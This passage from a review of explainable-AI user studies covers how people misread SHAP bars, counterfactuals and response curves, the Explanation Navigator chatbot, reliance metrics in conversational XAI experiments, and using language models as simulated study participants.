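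Showing both text and map worked best when a correct suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without an explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with a map alone. When one was good and the other bad, showing both text and map seemed to reduce accuracy by 3.9 points, although this fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). A designer can't know in advance which case will arise, because that would require knowing whether the suggestion is correct.

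#### Answers in a short passage

Pafla and colleagues gave 136 people eight questions with passages that contained the answers. BERT or a human had answered half of the questions wrongly, but participants believed that all the answers and explanations came from an AI. When asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death, BERT answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty", while the passage gave the title as Khagan.

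The researchers first collected explanations from 40 other people, who either highlighted words in the passage or wrote a justification. They then compared these with two kinds of machine-made saliency map and with ChatGPT's texts. The table shows how often participants correctly judged whether the answer was right. The two columns aren't directly comparable because the groups with text and the groups with highlighting had different questions.

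| Highlighting | Correct judgments | Text | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | None | 72.5% |
| Machine map (integrated gradients) | 80.8% | Written by people | 76.7% |
| Machine map (conservative LRP) | 72.5% | Written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Highlighted by people | 71.9% | Extract from the passage | 67.5% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% | | |

None of these differences were significant, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed real ones. The correctness of the answer had a much larger effect, with participants accurately judging 94.7% of correct answers but only 52.0% of wrong ones.

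People found human highlighting more helpful than either machine map. The integrated-gradients map got the lowest ratings, but participants scored highest when shown it. Pafla and colleagues suggest that participants who found the map unhelpful read the passage more carefully. Across the study, people who trusted the AI more did worse (a correlation of −0.38). Half of the AI's answers were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. That advantage would shrink if the AI were usually right.

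#### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the explanations covered different options. For the LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a short comment on every option and showed its output unedited. For the RAVEN puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only the option it had chosen. Comments on the other options give readers something to compare when the chosen one is wrong. Palod's results with arguments for and against fit this, while ChatGPT's texts in Pafla's study supported only the given answer.

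The tasks also differ in how well people can check the explanations. An LSAT argument is in words, so a reader can compare the explanation with the question line by line. For a RAVEN puzzle, the reader has to translate the explanation back into shapes. In Pafla's study, the passage was short enough that people could find the answer without help, so the explanations had little to add. Most of Palod's participants, by contrast, lacked the knowledge to test an argument about physics or chemistry.

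Participants can also recover from a wrong model answer more easily on the LSAT, where someone who rejects the model's answer and guesses has a one-in-three chance of being right, compared with one in seven on RAVEN. The two tasks also used different language models, so Cohen and colleagues can't say which of these differences mattered most. To find out, they could give two groups the same LSAT questions and ChatGPT-5 answers, with comments on all the options for one group and only on the chosen option for the other.

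## Keeping users from reading too much into an explanation

People can draw false conclusions from an explanation even when it is faithful to the model and correctly worded. For example, a user who sees the heatmap of the three-patch Model 1 may wrongly conclude that the output depends on C. The conclusions that a kind of explanation can support are its explanation scope, and users often don't notice when they go beyond it.

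### Three explanations of one credit score

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied this problem with a neural network that scores people who want a higher credit card limit. Scores run from 0 to 100, and applicants need at least 50 for approval. The network uses six features, including the number of loans a person has had and the percentage of payments they made on time. One applicant, Alex, scored 31. The researchers explained his score in three ways:

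- Feature importance bars show how many points each feature added to or took from his score, compared with an average applicant. The bars are SHAP values, so they do for a table what a heatmap does for an image.
- A counterfactual lists the smallest changes that would raise his score to 50.
- Response curves show how his score would change if one feature took other values and the rest stayed the same. Their technical name is individual conditional expectation, or ICE.

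No single explanation answers all four of the questions in the table.

| Question about Alex | Bars | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features affected his score most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did his number of loans count for or against him? | Yes | No | No |
| Would more loans raise or lower his score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could he change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

A simpler, invented model shows why some of the answers are "no". Suppose the model awards points for each feature separately and adds them up. If $g_i(x_i)$ is the number of points Alex gets for feature $i$ and $\bar g_i$ is the average across all applicants, the Shapley value of the feature is

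$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \bar g_i$$

| Feature | Alex's points | Average points | Bar | Effect of a slightly higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 5 | 12 | −7 | Lower score |
| On-time payment rate | 14 | 14 | 0 | Much higher score |
| Months since last late payment | 3 | 18 | −15 | Hardly any change |

Alex's number of loans counted against him, as shown by a bar of −7. The bar compares him with other people and doesn't show how his score would change if he had more or fewer loans. Taking out another loan would lower his score further, and he may already have too many. An applicant with too few loans could have the same bar and gain from another one.

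The smallest change that raises Alex's score to 50 might be a better on-time payment rate. A counterfactual would then list only that feature, which also has the steepest response curve, even though it contributed nothing to the gap between his score and the average. His last late payment lowered his score the most, but it has a nearly flat curve and doesn't appear in the counterfactual.

In this invented model, each feature's curve has the same shape for everyone. A neural network can combine features, so a better payment record might help someone with few loans much more than someone with many. With such a network, Alex's curve wouldn't show how another applicant's score would change. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) similarly warns that people tend to apply counterfactuals to unrelated cases.

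### Clear explanations and misplaced confidence

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people recognise what an explanation leaves out. The 200 online participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four explanations of predictions about disease risk. The researchers used only logistic regression and decision trees, which are simple enough to explain exactly, so unfaithful explanations couldn't have caused the participants' mistakes.

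For each explanation, participants judged one statement they could check against it and one they couldn't. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The table shows how often they were right about the statements they could check.

| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | 50% |

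Participants did much worse on the four statements, out of eight, where "cannot infer" was the right answer. Their best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, and guessing would give 33%. On average, they chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times. Participants who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what the explanations left out.

A clear explanation doesn't seem to protect against misreading. Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that the clearest explanations are the easiest to misread. However, although people read more into feature importance and the two-feature map than into counterfactuals, they didn't read significantly more into either than when they were shown the model itself. Each explanation was also tested with its own statements, some of which may have been harder than others. An explicit structure doesn't protect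 against misreading either, since participants tended to assume that the feature at the top of a decision tree was the most important, which isn't always true.

Users' confidence also didn't reliably show whether they had understood an explanation. On statements they could check, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. But on statements they couldn't check, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". This difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself. An interface therefore can't rely on users to ask for help when they have misread something.

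Chromik, Eiband and colleagues found in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) that people also overestimate how well they understand the model as a whole. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it or use what they know. The study used a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded red or blue according to its Shapley value, as in a heatmap. Forty participants worked with a moderator and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points.

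| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output for new requests | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made online participants feel that they understood more. But in the test, participants answered an average of only 2.85 of eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Everyone had seen the shading before the test, so the study can't show whether it helped them predict.

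Writing an explanation lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only when a moderator was present. Online participants spent less time on every task, and their ratings hardly changed until they saw their results. A low score might lower anyone's rating, even if they didn't learn where they had gone wrong. Still, an interface can easily let users predict a few outputs and then show them the model's answers. Most participants in both groups said the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding.

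### Why a second explanation didn't correct the first misreading

If people misread an explanation because it lacks the information they want, giving them that information should help. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested this idea in interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. Each interview lasted 70 to 90 minutes and had three stages.

In the first stage, participants saw the three explanations of Alex's score one at a time. They answered the four questions about the score using only the explanation in front of them, and described their reasoning. They generally read the displayed information correctly but rarely said that something was missing. The table counts the participants who drew each unsupported conclusion.

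| Explanation | What participants tried to infer from it | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Bars | How a change in a feature would affect the score | 4 |
| Bars | What Alex should change | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a feature had counted for or against him | 4 |
| Curves | Which features mattered most | 9 |
| Curves | Whether a feature had counted for or against him | 6 |
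| Curves | How other applicants' scores would change | 9 |

One participant reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low and Alex should increase them. One of the network's features is the percentage of available credit a person has already used. A high percentage could easily count against an applicant, and telling that applicant to increase it would be bad advice. The interviewers' questions may have encouraged some of these answers, since asking which three features had the biggest impact implies that the participant can tell.

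In the second stage, participants saw all three explanations on one dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. They tended to pick a favourite explanation and use it for everything. The participant who had wanted to increase the three features ranked features by their curves, then looked at the bars. The two rankings seemed to agree, and the participant took this as proof that curves can rank features.

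Another participant noticed that Alex's number of loans was at the peak of its curve and concluded that it had counted in his favour. The counterfactual didn't include taking out more loans, which seemed to confirm this. The conclusion would be correct in the invented model that adds up points, because a feature at its peak can't contribute fewer points than average, but it may be false in a neural network that combines features. People probably find such misreadings hard to give up because they sometimes lead to the right answer.

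In the third stage, participants questioned a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation method for each question, as the function-calling interfaces do. This made the right information easier to find, but many misreadings remained. Even after the chatbot had shown the bars, one participant still thought that the features in a counterfactual were the most important. Another insisted on using the curves to rank features because the curves showed both Alex's current position and the effect of changes.

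The chatbot answered participants' questions without telling them their earlier reasoning was wrong, so they could add the new explanation to what they believed and keep the misreading. Nine interviews can't show how common this is, and the chatbot always came last, after participants had used their interpretations twice. But the reasoning they described shows how a misreading can persist when the correct answer is on the screen.

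*Explanation Navigator* calls such explanations "leaky", a term adapted from software engineering. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the user's question. An explanation hides most of the details of how software produced it, which does no harm while she asks only about what it was designed to show. It becomes leaky when she needs a hidden detail to know whether a conclusion follows, and guesses it. To know that the bars don't show what Alex should change, for example, she has to know that they compare him with an average applicant.

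### How the Explanation Navigator works

The researchers then built a chatbot, also called the Explanation Navigator, that corrects the misreading before it answers the question. The design draws on education research on misconceptions. Students are more likely to give up a false belief when a text states it, explains why it is false and gives the correct alternative than when the text gives only the correct information.

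Suppose a user is looking at Alex's response curves and asks, "Which factor is the most important?" The Navigator goes through four steps.

1. It identifies what she wants to know, which is how the features rank.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can support an answer. Response curves can't.
3. It tells her so and gives the reason. Each curve comes from changing one feature while the others stay fixed, so it shows how the score would move and not how much the feature contributed to the current score.
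4. It shows the feature importance bars and explains why they suit her question. The curves stay on the screen, so she can compare the two.

If the explanation on the screen can answer the question, the Navigator uses it and skips the last two steps.

The second step relies on a knowledge base that the developers write in advance. It describes each explanation method's purpose, how it works, and its boundaries, meaning the conclusions it can't support. The first two columns of the table summarise the researchers' descriptions of bars and curves. The third column is an invented entry for a heatmap of the three-patch models.

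| | Feature importance bars | Response curve | Heatmap of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show how much each feature raised or lowered this applicant's score | Shows how this applicant's score changes with one feature | Shows how much each patch contributed to this output |
| Mechanism | Compares the applicant with an average one | Changes one feature and keeps the others fixed | Reveals the patches in every order and averages what each one adds |
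| Boundaries | No effects of changing a feature; no other applicants | No ranking of features; no other applicants | No effects of covering a patch; no sets of sufficient patches; no other images |

The boundaries include misreadings from the interviews, so a developer who adapts the Navigator should first watch some users interpret the explanations. If a misreading isn't listed, the language model has to infer from the purpose and mechanism whether the conclusion follows.

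The Navigator mentions only the limit that matters for the user's question. Xuan and colleagues had doubted that disclosing limits would be enough, partly because every explanation leaves out far too much to list. Waiting for a question avoids the long list, but a user who doesn't ask won't get the warning.

The Navigator can make mistakes too. The researchers checked 100 of the 1,251 questions that people typed during the online study, and the language model had chosen a suitable method for 83 of them. They didn't report a similar check of its warnings. A false warning could persuade a user to reject a conclusion that the explanation supports.

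### The online study

The online study had 316 participants, most with limited knowledge of AI. Half of them worked with feature importance bars and half with response curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions, with 51 to 54 people in each group:

- Explanation only: participants saw the explanation with a short note on what it shows.
- Scope disclosure: they could also question a version of the Navigator that stopped after the third step. It told them what the explanation couldn't support but didn't provide another one.
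- Full Navigator: they could question the version with all four steps.

Participants first studied the explanations for two sample applicants. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions, without the chatbot, about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the right choice was "cannot tell from this explanation".

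| Percentage correct | Explanation only | Scope disclosure | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, answerable questions | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Bars, unanswerable questions | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

On unanswerable questions, people did significantly better in each condition than in the one to its left. Both chatbots also significantly improved accuracy on answerable questions about bars. For curves, the full Navigator raised it by 13.4 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. If people had improved on unanswerable questions just by choosing "cannot tell" whenever they had doubts, they would have done worse on answerable ones. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on answerable questions, which makes sense because they handle those in the same way.

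Even after using the full Navigator, people gave a definite answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They also took the test straight after the practice, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

Some of the chatbot's advantage over the explanation alone may come from extra practice. Participants with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten for those without. They also saw instructions to look for what the explanation could and couldn't provide, with suggested questions similar to those in the test. One suggestion was to ask whether the explanation showed the most important factors for this applicant or for all applicants. In the test, participants then had to judge whether a certain factor was the most important for all applicants.

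The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because both groups saw the same page and spent almost the same time. The group with the full Navigator scored higher on unanswerable questions, by 16.0 points for bars and 26.3 for curves. Supplying a suitable explanation therefore helps people recognise the limits of the first explanation, perhaps because they can see what an answer to their question looks like.

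The online study had no group whose chatbot gave a suitable explanation without the warning, because that combination hadn't reliably corrected misreadings in the interviews. The study therefore shows that adding a second explanation to a warning helps, but the evidence that users given a second explanation also benefit from the warning comes from nine people. A developer whose chatbot already picks the right method could test this by showing the warning to half of the users.

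Warnings alone also had a drawback. People who saw bars with scope disclosure rated the explanation as less detailed than people who saw the same bars without a chatbot. Ratings were higher again with the full Navigator, which participants also found more useful. Only listing an explanation's limits may make it look worse without giving users anything to use instead.

Both the interviews and the online study used tabular data, where each feature has a name and a bar shows its importance. The researchers haven't tested the Navigator on image heatmaps, which people may misread in other ways. A knowledge base for heatmaps would have to include mistakes such as taking highlighting on a bird's head as proof that the network detected the eyebrow stripe. The interface could then show a concept explanation.

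## Testing an explanation against a saliency map

Matched bird parts, a list of concepts or a chatbot might help a birdwatcher more than a heatmap, but finding out takes an experiment. The result will depend on design choices, such as what participants have to do and what the comparison groups see.

### The task and the outcome

Researchers should first name the task that the explanation is meant to support. A birdwatcher using an identification app has to decide whether to accept the label "House Wren", while the app's developer wants to know which photographs the classifier will get wrong. An explanation that helps with one task can be useless for the other. Study participants should be people who might face the task, or who at least know about as much as those people do.

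The task determines which outcome to measure.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Participants predict the model's output on new inputs | Whether they would make better decisions with the model |
| Error detection | Participants pick out wrong outputs, or say where the model tends to fail | Whether they know the right answer |
| Decision accuracy | Compare participants' final decisions with the truth | Whether the explanation helped, or only the model's advice |
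| Reliance | Count how often participants follow right advice and wrong advice | Whether they understand the model or have just become more suspicious |
| Satisfaction | Ratings | Whether they learned anything |
| Trust | Ratings | Whether the model deserves it |

Simulatability and error detection suit the developer, and decision accuracy and reliance suit the birdwatcher. Satisfaction also matters, because people don't benefit from an explanation they won't open, but it can't replace the other measures.

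Researchers should choose one main outcome and publish the choice before they collect data. If an explanation has no effect, a study with six independent outcomes still has a 26% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

### Comparison groups, information and time

A test of a chatbot for the bird app could use four groups. The first sees only the app's label, and the second sees the label with a heatmap. The third sees matched parts and concepts on an ordinary page. The fourth gets the same content by asking the chatbot.

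| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Heatmap against label alone | Whether the heatmap helps at all |
| Page of parts and concepts against heatmap | Whether this content helps more than a heatmap |
| Chatbot against page | Whether conversation adds anything to the same content |

If a study compares only the chatbot with the heatmap, it can't show whether a difference comes from the content or the conversational format. The SimXAI user study by Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, had no heatmap group.

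The page should contain every answer the chatbot can give. Otherwise, the chatbot's users might do better just because they received more information. Time is harder to equalise. A fixed limit makes the groups comparable but may cut off slow typists, while unlimited time favours whichever interface keeps people busy longest. If researchers set no limit, they should report how long each group took and count extra time as a disadvantage.

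### Sample size and wrong answers

A common rule of thumb for comparing the average scores of two groups is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants in each group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. A study with $n$ people per group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$. In a loan experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was about 11 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take 16 × 121 / 25, or about 77 people per group, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take 484.

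The test also needs enough cases in which the model is wrong. If the model were right every time, an explanation that persuaded people to accept every answer would get a perfect score. But a model that is right 95% of the time is wrong in only one case in 20, so researchers usually add more cases that it gets wrong. Adding them can change which explanation scores higher.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose people choose between two options with advice from a model. If the model is right with probability $p$, and people follow a share $a$ of its right advice and a share $b$ of its wrong advice, then

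$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

The second term counts the cases where people reject wrong advice and so choose the right answer, since there are only two options. The table compares two invented groups.

| | Trusting users | Cautious users |
|---|---|---|
| Follow right advice | 90% | 80% |
| Follow wrong advice | 80% | 40% |
| Follow advice overall, if the model is right 70% of the time | 87% | 68% |
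| Correct decisions, if the model is right 50% of the time | 55% | 70% |
| Correct decisions, if the model is right 70% of the time | 69% | 74% |
| Correct decisions, if the model is right 80% of the time | 76% | 76% |
| Correct decisions, if the model is right 95% of the time | 86.5% | 79% |

When the model is right 70% of the time, the cautious users lose 7 points by rejecting more correct advice but gain 12 by rejecting more incorrect advice, so they score 5 points higher than the trusting users. The trusting users score less than the 70% they would have got by accepting every answer.

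The order reverses once the model is right more than 80% of the time. An explanation that makes people cautious could therefore score better in a study where half of the model's answers are wrong, but do harm in an app where nearly all of them are right. Researchers should report $a$ and $b$ separately so that readers can redo the calculation for their own model. The result will only be approximate, because people who see fewer mistakes may also become less careful.

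People often agree with a model simply because they reached the same answer themselves. To separate this from reliance, He and colleagues had participants decide once alone and again after seeing the model's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which a person adopts the model's answer. Two further measures show whether the switches were wise:

$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

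$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

RAIR stands for relative positive AI reliance and RSR for relative positive self-reliance. Suppose a participant's first answer differs from the model's advice in five of ten cases. The model is right in three of the five, and she switches in two of those. It is wrong in the other two, and she switches in one. Her switch fraction is 3/5, her RAIR is 2/3 and her RSR is 1/2. Perfect reliance would give 1 for both.

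Neither measure counts cases in which the person and the model initially make the same mistake. A good explanation might help the person notice and correct that mistake, so researchers should report those cases too. People may also think harder when they have to answer before seeing the model's label than they would in an app that shows it immediately.

### A chatbot against a dashboard

He and colleagues asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each participant judged ten applications, and the model's advice was right 70% of the time. One group saw the advice without explanations. A second group could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP bars, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out other values.

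Three more groups got the same five kinds of explanation through a chat. In the basic version, people clicked on prepared questions. The guided version also steered them towards the three features they had said mattered most to their own decision. In the third version, people typed freely and GPT-4 replied. The table shows group averages, in percent except for the last row.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Basic chat | Guided chat | GPT-4 chat |
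|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62 | 65 | 67 | 64 | 63 |
| Agreement with the model | 74 | 86 | 89 | 85 | 89 |
| RAIR | 35 | 50 | 60 | 52 | 48 |
| RSR | 57 | 29 | 23 | 26 | 11 |
| Minutes for the whole study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every group did worse on average than the model alone. Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw only the advice kept 57% of their right answers when the model contradicted them. Those who chatted with GPT-4 kept 11%, significantly fewer than those who used the dashboard. The overall differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.059).

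He and colleagues predicted that the chat would improve understanding, trust and appropriate reliance more than the dashboard would. They found no significant difference between the dashboard and either of the two button-based chats on any of these. People with the dashboard or a button-based chat gave higher ratings than people with advice alone on one trust scale, which measured whether they found the system understandable and predictable. Steering people back to their own reasons also did not significantly help.

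The researchers also measured understanding objectively by comparing the three features people named with the features that SHAP ranked highest. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the three other groups with explanations. However, participants had named the features that influenced their own decisions, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

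The higher over-reliance with GPT-4 fits the idea that fluent answers persuade people, but fatigue could also have contributed, since that group spent almost twice as long on the study as the dashboard group. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. The study also gave each person only three pieces of wrong advice, too few to distinguish the dashboard from the basic chat on RSR. The standard deviation of RSR in the dashboard group was 44 points, so by the rule of thumb, a study with about 61 people per group could reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 310 people per group.

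### Conversations about heatmaps

The experiments closest to the bird app tested conversation as an addition to a heatmap. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, recruited 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore. Half used a text chat to ask questions about a heatmap. They believed they were talking to a program, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half had no chat and read the same page for 15 minutes, the average length of a chat.

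Everyone took the same test before and after this. It showed five photographs that three networks had labelled identically, with a heatmap from each network. Participants had to choose the network that would be most accurate on other photographs. The table shows the percentage of correct choices; guessing would give 33%.

| Maps and activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38 | 53 |
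| LIME, reading | 37 | 40 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82 | 92 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81 | 79 |

Conversation improved people's choices significantly more than reading did. It also raised their trust in the explanation methods, but the researchers didn't check whether that trust was justified. They deliberately chose photographs on which the best network had the most sensible maps, covering several distinctive parts of the animal and little background. A participant could do well by learning to pick the network with the most sensible maps. That rule would have failed on photographs where a worse network had the more plausible map.

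In the chats, participants showed misunderstandings that a designer would be unlikely to predict. Several thought a heatmap showed heat given off by the animal, and one asked whether the system needed a heat sensor. Others thought LIME was the program that classified the photograph. Of the 397 questions, 271 were about basic ideas in machine learning or about what explanation methods are and how they work, and only 16 were about reading the picture. A short written introduction could answer many of these questions, but the study had no group that received one. The conversation group therefore got more information as well as a different interface.

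Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the human expert with a vision-language model. They trained it on conversations it had generated itself, after a second program removed statements it classified as false. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, chatted with the trained model, chatted with the original version, or read for 15 minutes. The groups' scores on the same kind of test changed by significantly different amounts (p = 0.007), and people who used the trained model did best. But the researchers divided each group among four kinds of heatmap, leaving about five people per combination. The study suggests that a chatbot can do some of the expert's work, but it can't show for which kind of heatmap.

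Zhang and colleagues considered other objective tests unsuitable for photographs because people can recognise most objects without an explanation. This is a good reason not to ask participants what a photograph shows, but researchers can still ask them what the network will output, as Alqaraawi and colleagues did, as long as the test includes photographs the network gets wrong.

### The same explanations with and without questions

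In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) kept the explanations the same and changed only how people reached them. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. One group read a report containing all the explanations. The other clicked on questions from a list and saw the same explanations one at a time in a chat window.

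The experiment had three phases.

1. Participants predicted the model's output for several people without seeing any explanations, which measured what they could guess from general knowledge.
2. They then studied further cases. For each, they made a prediction, saw the model's output and the explanations, and predicted the output for a slightly changed version of that person.
3. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the people from the first phase again, without help.

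The groups didn't differ significantly at the start, but people who had asked questions did significantly better in the final phase (p = 0.004). They didn't feel that they understood the model better and were no more confident, so ratings alone would not have shown the effect.

The result is good evidence that choosing what to read can help people learn, but the study has limits. Participants didn't type questions, so it didn't test conversation in ordinary language. The changed cases in the second phase were close variants of those in the test, because participants in a pilot study had struggled to apply what they learned to very different cases. The researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded some participants for justifying their final predictions with an invented, irrelevant feature called "Work Life Balance". This may have removed people who had learned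 little from the explanations, and excluding people for what they do after the groups have been treated differently can bias the comparison. The remaining groups were almost the same size, at 54 and 53, which is mildly reassuring.

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 people who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions, and usually asked about the most important features first, then about what would happen if one feature changed. Both groups rated the answers to these "what if" questions as the least useful. More motivated people may both ask more and learn more, so the comparison doesn't prove that this order of questions works better.

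A smaller experiment found no benefit from conversation. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people with experience of business decisions to predict how many bicycles a rental service would rent out. Everyone saw the model's predictions and a plot for each feature. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made mistakes people could catch with common sense, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

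One group could question a chatbot based on a language model, and the other could open a page of fixed questions and answers. The researchers based that page on the topics the chatbot was meant to cover and on questions people had asked in a pilot. During practice, participants learned how far each prediction was from the truth. The researchers then tested the participants on new cases without either kind of help.

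Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48% of questions about how the model worked (guessing would give 20%) and identified where it was most wrong in 33% of cases (guessing would give 17%). The two groups did not differ on any of these measures. Many participants hardly used the help, and about 21 people per group was probably too few to detect anything but a large difference. The study had no group without help, so participants may have beaten the model through common sense alone.

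Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary and plan a larger study, but their design is still a useful model for an image experiment. Researchers could train a bird classifier on too few photographs and offer people a heatmap, a written guide or a chatbot. Participants would then have to say, without that help, which birds or backgrounds confuse the classifier.

### How later papers cite these results

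Some later papers describe conversation as more successful than the experiments show. He and colleagues write in their abstract that a conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard. Their tests found no significant difference in either, and in their conclusion they write only that both were "slightly" higher.

Kruschel and colleagues cite the experiment by He and colleagues as evidence that conversation improves satisfaction and reduces the time people need to find information. That experiment didn't measure the time needed to find a particular fact, and people in the chat groups spent between 11 and 28 minutes longer on the whole study than people with the dashboard. The groups didn't differ significantly in how useful, clear, complete and coherent they rated the explanations. Kruschel and colleagues also cite the same experiment, together with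 those by Slack and Mindlin, for faster answers, higher objective understanding and higher trust. Slack's experiment supports the claim about faster answers, and Mindlin's supports the claim about understanding. Kruschel and colleagues correctly cite He and colleagues for the risk of over-reliance.

*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) also cites He's experiment as evidence of increased perceived understanding, increased trust and over-reliance. Only the over-reliance is well supported, and the dashboard caused it too. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper reports the results of the 2023 experiment correctly, but its introduction doesn't mention that a human expert had answered the questions, so a reader could easily take those results as evidence for chatbots.

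Mindlin and colleagues make the opposite mistake when they describe the TalkToModel study as relying on qualitative feedback, although it counted how many questions people answered correctly. Anyone who cites an experiment for or against conversation should check its comparison groups and statistical tests, because the abstract may not match them.

### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting several hundred people is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models as participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published human studies for 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They told each model to act as a participant, gave it one of the explanations and recorded its answers. They checked whether the models' answers ranked the explanations in the same order as people's answers had.

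They didn't expect a language model to match people's scores. Write $\mu(i)$ for people's average score with explanation $i$ and $\epsilon(i)$ for how far the language model's average is from it. If people do better with explanation $i$ than with $j$, the language model is certain to preserve that order when

$$|\epsilon(i) - \epsilon(j)| < |\mu(i) - \mu(j)|$$

Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another, and a language model scores 90% and 88%. The model's scores are 26 and 29 points higher than people's, but they still rank the explanations correctly because these errors differ by only 3 points, less than the 5-point gap between the human scores.

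| Human task | Order in the human study | Models that reproduced the order exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to predict blood alcohol | Counterfactuals, causal explanations, no explanation | 8 of 14 |
| Predict income | Advice with similar cases, no advice, advice with feature attributions | 4 of 14 |
| Improve a diabetes model | Information about data and model, about data, about model | 6 of 14 |
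| Decide whether to see a recommended film | Six explanation conditions | None |

In the fifth study, people had been more willing to follow advice for getting a loan when it required smaller changes. All 14 models showed the same tendency, though weakly in some cases. For films, the correlation between the models' rankings and the human ranking ranged from 0.41 to 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

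Kenny and colleagues emphasise that every model's average correlation across the five studies was positive. When only three explanations are ranked, a positive correlation is easy to get by chance, because half of the possible orders correlate positively with the right one. One in six matches it exactly, so random rankings would produce about two exact matches among 14 models. The models produced more than that on all three tasks with three conditions. However, they probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 14 independent tests.

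The income study had a second task, in which participants worked out someone's profession from a short biography. The language models did this so well without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues therefore moved the biographies to an appendix and used the income task for the main result. Their reason is sensible, but leaving out a task after seeing its data can make the models' agreement with people look better than it is. Language models could also do too well without help in a test of the bird app, because one that already recognises wrens is a poor substitute for a novice.

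The income task also can't show whether explanations improve on advice alone, because the group without explanations received no advice either. None of the five studies gave the language models a heatmap of a photograph. The models received feature attributions as text and numbers, so the results don't show whether a model would misread a heatmap in the ways people do.

The models were more likely to rank two conditions in the same order as people did when the human difference between them was large (a correlation of 0.54 across 26 comparisons). They are therefore least dependable for choosing between explanations of similar quality, which is where researchers most need help. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 responses per condition, because samples of that size usually gave the same ranking as all of a model's responses, though that ranking can still differ from the human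 one. They recommend using the method in addition to user studies, and it seems best suited to finding confusing instructions or dropping weak designs before people take part.

### Common flaws

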